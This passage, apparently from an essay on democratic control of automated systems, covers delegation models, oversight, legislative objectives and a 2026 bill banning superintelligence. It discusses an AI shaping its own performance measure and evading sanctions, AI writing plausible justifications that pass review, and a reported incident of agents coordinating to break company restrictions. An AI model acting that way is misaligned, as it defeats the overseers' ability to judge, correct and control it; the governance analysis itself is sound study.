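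Pamuk's own examples suggest a reason to keep part of Binns's approach. The students in "Catch and Revoke" are foreign nationals, so they cannot vote. A government could justify the system to its citizens in full, admit that it revokes many visas by mistake, and find that most voters didn't mind. Pamuk says that political accountability supplements court challenges over violated rights, and those challenges help when a right exists and a court will enforce it. But if politics alone sets the standard, the people who bear the errors need either votes or allies. Binns's test at least depends on whether the people who lose have reason to accept the terms.

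### A very open county

Allegheny County was the only jurisdiction that could give Brauneis and Goodman a full answer, so it is the best test of whether openness is enough. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the county's Family Screening Tool produces a risk score from records of earlier child-welfare cases, mental health care, disability, homelessness, courts, jail and juvenile probation. A call screener uses the score and her own judgement to decide whether to refer the child for an in-person investigation.

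Experts from the Auckland University of Technology developed the tool with the county. Few public bodies have done as much as the county, which published much of its data and information about its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

Pamuk describes the result as a disagreement among academics. The designers reported in a working paper that the tool had reduced racial bias, and the evaluation the county commissioned found no significant racial bias. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues argued in 2022 that the tool's predictions contained racial disparities, which screeners had reduced because they distrusted its recommendations. This example of human review is more encouraging than that of the hospital's doctors, but it depended on staff being willing to doubt the software. Virginia Eubanks claimed that the tool discriminates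 against poor people and families already known to the child-welfare system. Pamuk criticises the designers for promoting accuracy and equity, which hardly anyone opposes, without publicly defending the choices and trade-offs behind the tool. Pamuk also faults county officials for never giving such a defence in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

The case supports her claim that disclosure alone does not produce accountability. It is weaker evidence for her remedy, because by her own account the county never tried it. Experts also disagree about a factual question, whether the tool widens racial disparities, so officials who defended its effects in public would have to rely on one of the disputed studies. Herzog's worry about citizens who face two camps of experts applies here. An official could tell a public meeting how many families the county was willing to investigate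 needlessly to find one more child in danger, and parents could say what they thought of that number. If they then asked whether the tool stayed within that number, and did so equally for Black and white families, the official would have to refer them to the researchers.

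## Delegating to an agent who knows more

An official who refers parents to the researchers relies on people who know more than she does, and the legislators who set up her agency rely on her in much the same way. Political scientists have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in the US Congress. They have worked out fairly precisely how much power a legislature should give an agency whose decisions it cannot check, but their answer depends on assumptions that are often false for automated systems.

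### How much discretion to give

An influential model comes from Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*. In its simplest form it has a legislature, an agency and a single scale. Suppose the scale measures how harshly the welfare agency's search for fraud falls on claimants. The legislature's ideal result is 0. A positive number means that the agency wrongly accuses too many people, and a negative number means that it lets too much fraud through. The result depends on the agency's policy and on a shock:

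result = policy + shock

The shock stands for whatever legislators don't know when they write the law, such as how accurate the claim records are. It is equally likely to take any value between −R and R, so R measures the legislature's ignorance. The agency sees the shock before it acts, but it has its own ideal result, A, which lies between 0 and R. For example, an agency whose managers get credit for every fraud they catch would probably want a harsher result than the legislature.

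The legislature moves first and sets a limit, d, on the agency's discretion, which is how far it may depart from the policy laid down for it (here, 0). The agency then sees the shock and picks a policy between −d and d that brings the result as close to A as it can. With R = 10, A = 4 and a limit of 6, this happens:

| Shock | Policy the agency wants | Policy it can adopt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
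| −10 | 14 | 6 | −4 |
| −6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| −2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | −6 | −6 | 4 |

If the shock is −2 or higher, the agency gets what it wants, and the result is 4 points too harsh for the legislature. If the shock is lower, the limit prevents the agency from getting all it wants, and the result falls between −4 and 4. So the legislature is never worse off with the limit than without it, and the limit nearly always helps when the shock is below −2, which happens in two cases out of five.

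To compare limits, count the legislature's loss as the square of the distance from 0, so that large misses matter much more than small ones. With a limit of 6, the agency gets its way 60% of the time, at a loss of 16. In the other 40% of cases the average loss is 5.3, which makes 11.7 overall. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Discretion | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None (policy fixed at 0) | 33.3 |
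| Limit of 3 | 16.2 |
| Limit of 6 | 11.7 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 |

A legislature this ignorant gets better results by giving a biased agency full discretion than by setting the policy itself. A limit of 3 is slightly worse than no limit, because the agency often foresees a large shock but the limit keeps it from responding enough. Legislators who tighten the rules after a scandal could therefore get results further from what they wanted.

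The best limit is d = R − A. This limit, or any looser one, constrains the agency only when the shock is very low. Loosening it a little raises the results in all those cases, which helps where the result is below 0 and hurts where it is above. The two effects cancel when these results are spread evenly from −A to A. The lowest possible result is d − R, so this happens when d − R = −A. The agency then gets the result it wants in a share 1 − A/R of cases, and the results in the other cases average 0. The average bias that the legislature accepts is therefore A(1 − A/R), or 2.4 in the example.

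If the legislature's ignorance doubles, so that R = 20, the best limit rises from 6 to 16 and the average bias from 2.4 to 3.2. Greater ignorance therefore justifies more delegation but leaves the legislature with less control. A larger A lowers the best limit, which fits what political scientists call the ally principle, that a principal should give more discretion to agents who share its goals. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2009) shows that both patterns can fail when the unknown fact has only a limited number of possible values, and that a principal may then prefer an amateur agent.

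### What legislatures actually delegate

Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 important US laws from the decades after the Second World War and measured the share of each law's provisions that let the executive make policy. Congress delegated least in bills from the committees for taxes, the budget and its own rules, and most in bills from the Armed Services Committee. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what was best. In 1973, Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11%. Legislators understand an 11% rise, but few know much about smokestack filters, so this part of the evidence fits the model.

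Legislators sometimes delegate even when they understand the issue, as Congress did with military base closures. Members knew which bases were in their districts, and for twelve years after 1976 they prevented any closures. In 1988 they had an independent commission choose which bases to close. The defence secretary and then Congress had to accept or reject its list whole, so no member could save an individual base by amendment. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganising 54 more, and the list took effect.

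One clause in that law is relevant to writing objectives for software. Herbert Bateman, a congressman from Virginia, persuaded his colleagues to require that the savings from each closure exceed its costs within six years. He wanted to protect Fort Monroe, which still contained unexploded Confederate shells. The savings from closing it would not have covered the cleanup for at least 25 years, and the commission spared it. The clause looked like ordinary accounting, but it also exempted the bases in the worst condition.

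Other researchers have tested whether legislatures give less discretion to agencies they distrust. Huber and Shipan (2012), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, name four factors that shape discretion, including conflict between the legislature and the agency and between the two legislative chambers. They measured discretion by the length of US states' laws on managed care in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They reasoned that longer laws contain more detail and leave officials less to decide, according to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a student summary of their work. The measure is crude, since a law can be both long and vague. Their case study, *Legislation, Agency Policymaking, and Medicaid in Michigan*, covers Michigan, where the number of people eligible for Medicaid grew by nearly 25% between 1990 and 1994. They found that divided government,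 in which different parties control the legislature and the executive, mattered there as they expected.

Yet Lavertu (2013) reanalyzed data that earlier researchers had used to link delegation with divided government, and found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation far more reliably. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, point out that a party controlling both branches has a friendly agency today, but its opponents will eventually win an election and inherit whatever powers it delegated. In the model, this means A can change after the legislature has fixed d.

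Evidence on legislatures' own capacity is more worrying for the control of software. Bitzer, in *Deciding to Delegate*, studied welfare laws that sixteen US states passed between 1998 and 2000 and found that more professional legislatures gave agencies less discretion. Boushey and McGrath (2016) observe that in most states a part-time "citizen legislature" faces a fully professional executive, and they argue that it delegates more out of necessity. In the model, legislators choose d, but a legislature without the staff to write a sensible limit on a fraud-detection model isn't really making that choice.

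### Supervising work one cannot judge

Setting a limit is only useful if somebody finds out when the agency exceeds it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of finding out. In "police patrols", legislators or their staff routinely inspect an agency's work for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give affected people and watchdogs the means to complain, and investigate when someone does. Alarms save legislators time and require little expertise. A claimant whose payments stopped by mistake can complain without knowing how the software scored her.

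*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed to provide it. But complaints alone do not correct errors. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that individual legislators sometimes have to intervene before the formal mechanisms work, and people can complain for a long time before anyone does. Some errors also draw no complaints. A sick patient whom the hospital software passed over never learned that she had missed a place in the programme, so she did not know she had reason to complain.

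Even a legislature that learns an agency has departed from its instructions may be unable to correct it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Suppose the House of Representatives will accept 3 honest people flagged for each extra fraud caught, the President will accept 11, and they compromise on 6. The agency then sets its software to 9. The House wants to return to 6, but the President prefers 9 and vetoes the bill. Even under perfect monitoring, the agency can choose any number from 3 to 11 without fear of correction, because every change would make the House or the President worse off.

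McCubbins and colleagues think this happened with the Clean Air Act, although in that case the courts upset the bargain. Judges read the 1970 law as requiring the EPA to prevent significant deterioration where the air was already clean. Congress could not recover its original compromise, but in 1977 it required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain the reasons for each decision more clearly, which might at least prevent similar surprises.

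They generally advise constraining agencies in advance. Legislators who know what they want should write it into the law, and those who don't can still design procedures that favour the people they mean to help. For instance, US drug companies must prove that a drug is safe before they sell it, but the government has had to prove that a chemical is dangerous before banning it. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. Procedures can also slow an agency down. If it must announce a plan, take comments and answer them on the record, opponents have time to organise before the new policy gains supporters.

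A legislature could use these tools on software without understanding how it works. It could require the welfare agency to show that its fraud model works before using it, so that claimants don't have to prove afterwards that it failed. But these procedures often don't apply. As Mulligan and Bamberger explained, US agencies can buy a system without the public comment that a new rule would need, and when a supplier updates a model overnight, nobody has time to organise.

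Procedures may also help the wrong people. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the theory on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In the comment process, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the people the reform was meant to benefit. The author acknowledges that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. Still, a comment period on a fraud model might well attract more submissions from software companies than from claimants.

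Legislators who receive those submissions have to decide whom to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a field divided between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and others who assume that oversight will prevent this. Their later book, *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), replaces both assumptions with conditions under which people can learn from a better-informed speaker. In the version that Lupia (2004) presents, a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker who may be lying tells her whether one is better or worse than the other. If she has no other reason to trust him, she will believe him only if she thinks he knows which option is better and they have interests in common.

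Three outside forces can make up for missing trust: a chance that someone will verify the claim, a penalty for lying, and visible effort by the speaker. Jurors rely on the first two when they believe a witness they have never met, because lawyers will cross-examine him and perjury is a crime. Similarly, if a vendor would earn $2 million by exaggerating its software's accuracy and lose $5 million if caught, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 40%. A legislator who knows that auditors test most such claims therefore has good reason to believe the vendor, even if she can't follow the tests.

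But these are conditions for persuasion, and a persuasive, honest speaker can still be wrong. The maker of the hospital software could have truthfully sworn that it predicted costs accurately, so a penalty for lying would not have exposed the fault.

### Three assumptions that software strains

In the model, the legislature knows the agency's bias. It can often guess officials' leanings from their careers and from who appointed them, but software can have a bias that nobody intended or has noticed, as the hospital's did. Suppose the legislature believes that A is 4 and sets its limit at 6, but A is really 8. Its expected loss is then 35.2, worse than the 33.3 from fixing the policy itself. If it knows only that A is equally likely to be 0 or 8, its best limit tightens to about 5.4 and its expected loss is 18.5, compared with 11.7 when it knew that A was 4. But software is easier to test than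 a person, because researchers can run it on thousands of past cases and measure its bias directly, if somebody gives them the records.

The model also assumes that the limit holds. Conventional software obeys some limits more reliably than any official. A program that may flag at most 400 claims will stop at 400, even if its manager has a target to meet. A rule against treating minorities unfairly is different, because someone must first put it into measurable terms, which brings the usual problems of proxies. If the limit fails entirely, the agent has unlimited discretion and the legislature's loss is A². With R = 10, delegation then beats a fixed policy only while A is below about 5.8, so a legislature that cannot enforce limits should be much more selective about its agents.

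Finally, the model has one agent that both sees the shock and chooses the policy, whereas real agencies consist of many people who disagree. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* shows that hierarchy inside an agency is enough to undermine the ally principle, so appointing a like-minded director may not have the effect that legislators expect. A vendor adds another level. If the agency wants a result of 4 and its vendor's software pushes the result 4 points further, the legislature faces a bias of 8 and the loss of 35.2 just described. The agency may not notice the extra bias, because it has bought from the vendor the knowledge that the model assumes it already has. It still answers to the legislature for the policy, but it is also an ignorant principal in its dealings with the vendor.

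### When the gap in ability is extreme

Oddly, the formula implies that the legislature should keep delegating no matter how much more an AI system knows than the legislature does. With A = 4 and R = 200, for example, the best limit is 196, and the average bias is 3.92. This follows because the model assumes that the legislature still knows the agent's bias and can enforce the limit.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a legislature would lose these abilities too. He thinks theories of government assume that those who govern have roughly the same kind of mind as the people they govern. Legislators can't do a central banker's job, but their staff economists can tell them whether inflation is on target. Rost calls such a gap bounded. He then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a narrow legal role such as checking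 that countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. He even assumes that it is trying to do its job.

He judges this arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures in four. The system's role would tend to grow, and everything would depend on a single system, but better design might fix these two problems. The other two are that citizens could not assess the reasons for the system's decisions and could not effectively contest its power, even if it never abused that power. He thinks these require new political theory.

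His most useful point is that checks which normally work separately would fail together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge for themselves. A central bank may explain itself badly but still have to answer to a legislative committee, and politicians can replace its governor. Overseers of such an AI system learn little from disclosures they can't interpret or answers they can't evaluate, and they don't know when to impose a sanction or whether the system could evade it.

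Rost thinks the best case for AI authority is that people could judge such a system only by its results, as they judge a good doctor, but that this leads to a regress. Overseers need a measure of results, and somebody has to know whether it captures what people care about. The system might be the only one able to tell, and might also be able to shape the measure in its own favour. The hospital software, which predicted costs well and sickness badly, was a milder case of this problem.

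Rost also describes how limits could erode without anyone breaking a rule. Legislators who see the system perform well might keep voting to give it more tasks. Each vote would be democratic, but together they would leave elected bodies with less and less to decide. In a crisis, the system might act outside its mandate and succeed, and politicians would be tempted to approve the action afterwards.

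Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility, and how far this applies to present systems depends on that distinction. COMPAS, the sentencing software in the Loomis case, was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy, although a competent statistician could have understood it. A system is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access. The fraud model and the hospital software, like COMPAS, are opaque rather than incomprehensible. Rost concedes that if advanced AI turned out to be merely opaque, its lack of public justification would be a technical problem that researchers might solve.

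Rost also answers the charge that democratic standards were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He replies that he hasn't rigged the standards, because applying them to existing institutions produced varied results. That seems fair, but the argument is circular in another way. Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail by definition, and the argument can't show whether a given system has reached that point. He also considers only one AI system, and acknowledges that several with different objectives might check each other. This would supply the verification that Lupia and McCubbins look for, unless the systems shared the same faults.

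Administrative law offers some hope, because courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to ask which parts of AI governance people could delegate to AI systems. US law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" and to be explicit when it delegates a major question. Judges who can't tell whether a pollution standard is correct can still check that the agency considered the whole record, gave reasons, and did not invent those reasons afterwards. Agencies must also let affected people comment, which brings in knowledge that the experts lack. Caputo thinks similar rules could govern AI systems, so that sound procedure makes up for what overseers don't understand.

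He would reserve some matters for people, or at least for AI under close human direction. These include the thresholds for critical risks and the use of autonomous AI in the military. His examples show how hard it is to separate these matters from those he would delegate. In one, an AI system works out the threshold at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. Like the caseworker with a flagged claim, that person will often be able to say no but have little basis for doing so.

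The comparison with courts is weakest when it comes to reasons. Judges can follow an agency's reasons once it states them, and they can catch an official whose emails contradict her account. An AI system that can write a plausible justification for any decision could pass this kind of review regardless of what produced the decision. Caputo looks to interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and to monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He suggests that these could reveal more about an AI system's motives than anyone can learn about an official's. If so, the problem was opacity and administrative law has a good deal to offer, but otherwise judges would be reviewing only how well the justification is written.

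Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that the law he borrows from is changing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. Legal limits on delegation may also restrain legislatures less than lawyers expect. Walters and Ash (2023) found that legislatures delegate somewhat less when courts enforce such limits, but that the effect is weak compared with other influences. Legislators also need to be able to say what they want before they can give an agency an intelligible principle. If they tell an agency only to use AI "responsibly", a court will have very little basis for judging whether the agency has complied.

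## Setting objectives in law

Legislators who want to be more specific than "responsibly" can copy a well-tested model from central banking. Most rich democracies let a central bank set interest rates, although few members of parliament could explain how it forecasts inflation. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it chooses its own aim, and instrument independence if it chooses how to pursue an aim set by someone else. They thought a central bank should have only instrument independence.

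In Britain, a 1998 law requires the Bank of England to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Treasury defines stable prices each year, currently as 2% inflation, and a nine-member Bank committee sets interest rates. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The US Congress left more to its experts. It set the goals of stable prices and maximum employment, and the Federal Reserve itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

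### Why legislators can judge a central bank

People who aren't economists can supervise this arrangement because it has few goals, a public measure, regular testimony and a power to revise. The number of goals matters because an agency with ten can always point to one that it is meeting. A House of Lords committee warned in 2023 that the government had added too many extra considerations to the Bank's remit. The national statistics office calculates the measure, so the Bank isn't judged by its own figures. The governor also answers a parliamentary committee's questions several times a year, even in years when nothing has gone wrong, so the committee's members learn what a normal answer sounds like.

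New Zealand has changed its central bank's legal objective twice. A 1989 law made price stability the goal, a Labour-led government added employment in 2018, and a new government removed the employment goal in 2023. Voters could influence these changes by electing governments, without knowing anything about the bank's models.

Legislators can see that a public target has been missed without knowing whom to blame. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. Any member of parliament could see that the Bank of England had missed its target by about nine percentage points, but not how much of the miss a better central bank would have avoided. Brennan's objection about the Full Employment Party therefore still applies when the target is public. But the target does give legislators an occasion to demand an explanation, which they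 can ask outside economists to assess.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew general principles for delegation from this experience in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would insulate an agency from politicians only if the legislature can specify the goal, the public's preferences about it are fairly stable, politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves, and experts are confident that the available tools work. He adds that such an agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

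The welfare agency's threshold fails that last test. Accepting 11 wrongful flags to catch one more case of fraud is a choice about who is harmed by mistakes, so under Tucker's principles an elected official should set the threshold.

### Three systems that are less like inflation

A benefits system most resembles the central bank. A legislature could set two targets, one for wrongful suspensions and one for money lost to fraud, question the minister about both every year, and change them when it liked. Measurement would be the hard part, even if someone outside the agency checked a random sample of unflagged claims. Under the loose threshold in the earlier example, 30 frauds remain among 9,000 unflagged claims. Inspectors who checked 1,000 of those claims would expect to find about three frauds, but could easily find one or six by chance. A small agency would have to pool several years of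 checks to tell whether it had met its fraud target. A national agency with millions of claimants could draw a bigger sample.

Legislators have trouble even naming a goal for recommender systems, the software that ranks what people see online. If they told a social network to promote accurate news, they would be deciding what people ought to read, and in the United States the constitutional protection of speech would probably stop them. Progress toward a goal would also be hard to measure, because the company holds the data on how people use its feed and researchers disagree about what feeds do to teenagers' mental health. Executives tend to testify after scandals, but engineers may change the ranking every week. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore leaves the goal to the company. It requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings, and the largest must also assess the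 risks they create for society and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Users get some choice over their own feeds, but the public has little say over what the default feed maximises.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are the hardest to set objectives for in law. One model may write software, draft a complaint to a landlord and answer medical questions, and no short list of goals covers all three. Developers publish test scores, but they choose which scores to publish, and models improve so fast that a test can become too easy within a year or two. Tucker's requirement that the tools be known to work is also unmet, because methods for making these models behave as intended are still unreliable. Legislators have mostly responded by stating what such a model must not do.

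### Five ways to write an objective

The form of words a legislature chooses affects how much it has to know and how much it gives away.

| Legal form | What it might tell the welfare agency | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Pay people what they are owed and prevent fraud | Nearly any design complies |
| Required metric | Keep wrongful suspensions below 1% of claims | Officials improve the figure at the expense of something it omits |
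| Forbidden purpose | Never score people by nationality | Other data, such as language, reveal nationality |
| Duty to give reasons | Publish a yearly defence of the threshold | The reasons are fluent and uninformative |
| Mandate to a standards body | Meet the technical standard for public-sector AI | The body makes the value judgment |

American food aid shows how a required metric can go wrong. The federal government calculates an error rate for each state, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Under a 2025 law, states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. Turning away an eligible family doesn't raise that rate, because the government tracks wrongful refusals separately and attaches no such charge to them. A state could therefore protect its budget by demanding more paperwork, which would prevent some overpayments but also drive away some people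 who qualify. A lay legislator could spot this problem if someone asked her what the error rate doesn't count.

A duty to give reasons requires less foresight. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned a decision by the federal road-safety agency to drop its requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had found fault with the seat belts but never explained why it hadn't simply required airbags, and the judges could see that gap without knowing how many lives airbags would save. A duty to give reasons works best when officials have skipped an obvious question, and less well when they have prepared an answer to every question a court might ask.

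Prohibitions suit lay legislators, who need to know only which uses of AI they find intolerable. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans several practices, and these bans have applied since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life. The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so a company can violate it without intending harm.

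The scope of the EU AI Act's prohibitions can depend on single words. The Act prohibits predicting, based *solely* on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, so a tool that also uses a criminal record, as COMPAS does, would probably be legal. The manipulation ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

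The Act sets broad requirements for systems that it permits but considers high-risk, including those that decide on public benefits, and leaves the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. A company that follows the finished standards is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights, though the EU has delayed this duty.

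The EU's AI Act requires only that the risk remaining after a company's precautions be "acceptable". If a standard spells out what is acceptable, its drafters have more than instrument independence, because they choose part of the objective. The Bank of England would be in a similar position if the Treasury told it to aim for "reasonable" inflation. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, where companies can send far more staff than consumer groups can. The public has also had trouble reading such standards because the standards bodies sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to release several, including some on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. Legislators could keep more control if the standard explained how to measure an error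 rate and a minister set the maximum.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress that would ban a type of AI system, whatever its purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The summary they released first, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

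Under the bill as introduced, a system that only matches human performance no longer counts as superintelligence. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell these systems.

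The bill would also ban systems much closer to today's. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which the bill describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they also include the capacities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

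The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies themselves admit they don't fully understand or control what they are building. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters who work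 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though he considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Critics object to both the aim and the wording. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, says a ban would sacrifice lower costs for families as well as medical and scientific advances. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and might accept a pause lasting years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also calls the bill naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do.

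A small example shows why Marcus is right about measurement. Suppose the department tests a system on 100 tasks and it beats people on 49, so it is legal. If an official then decides that translation, one of the tasks it won, counts as four tasks because the test covers four languages, the system has won 52 out of 103, which is more than half, and its developers may have committed a crime. The official would also have to decide whether "human performance" means an average person's or an expert's. Sanders's office compares the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, but inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas a system's score depends on decisions like these.

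Counting training operations is more objective, which may be why the bill uses it for the pause. But the number is only a proxy for what a system can do, and it goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes the full limit today would take a sixteenth of it in four years. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, 10^25, to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, but it lets the Commission change the figure. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley sets its limit at 10^26 and, according to Congress Docket, would let the energy secretary propose another definition for Congress to approve. That arrangement resembles the yearly inflation target, and it seems the better design for a number that will need revising.

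The precursor list, by contrast, may already cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. A developer could also break the law unintentionally, because the penalties extend to recklessness. The sponsors might welcome a law that stopped the leading companies at once, but a ban on possessing any model with one listed trait could affect a hospital as well as OpenAI. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs.

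Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The original bill mentions the term once and doesn't define it. A definition would have to distinguish a researcher who uses AI to write code from an AI that does the research, and companies are moving gradually from one to the other. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was contributing to the research.

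Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Under it, developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to "a capable independent authority" that they could control them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, and means legislators don't have to define superintelligence. The authority would have to decide how much control is enough, so its competence and independence become the main questions.

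### Who helps legislators understand

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 to 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office wrote about 750 reports, which usually set out options and left the choice to Congress. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Defense Department, which was starting a large missile defence programme, wanted the paper withdrawn. The office had outside experts review the paper and stood by it, giving Congress a challenge to the Pentagon's physics that few legislators could have made on their own.

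A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Critics called it slow and said other bodies duplicated its work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. Instead, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service still answers members' questions. Both do careful work, but neither has a board of legislators from both parties whose job is to decide which technologies Congress needs to understand.

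European parliaments kept their technology assessment offices but organised them differently. In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators carry out the studies themselves with the help of scientists. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's office since 1990, while Britain's office employs advisers who write short briefings for members. The French design probably gives fewer politicians a deeper understanding than the British one does. These offices are not secure in Europe either, since Denmark's board lost its public funding in 2011. It is hard to show how often any of them has changed a law, because a member who reads a briefing might have voted the same way without it.

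Ireland has tried a committee devoted to AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists some of the committee's 85 recommendations, which include making the committee permanent. Members have spent a year learning what to ask, and that knowledge is of little use to parliament once the committee dissolves. The committee also wants every public body that uses AI in public services to publish a yearly report on the benefits, the disadvantages and any inequalities it has found. With a permanent committee to read these reports, Ireland would have something like the Bank of England's regular testimony. But the public bodies would be reporting on themselves, and the committee can only make recommendations.

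### Judges and the president

American legislators now have more reason to write laws precisely. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still learn from an agency's experience. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example, saying that Congress can barely see a week ahead on the subject and so is bound to leave gaps in the law.

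Suppose a law lets a welfare agency suspend a payment only on "reliable evidence", and the agency decides that a high fraud score is enough. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge decides whether that reading is correct, rather than only whether it is reasonable. This change might well help claimants, but it would often hurt a regulator trying to stretch an old law to cover a new kind of AI. Congress can still explicitly authorise an agency to define a term or set a threshold, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The ruling therefore limits agencies more when a law is vague than when it explicitly delegates a decision to them, but a legislature with few technical advisers may not notice which of its words are vague.

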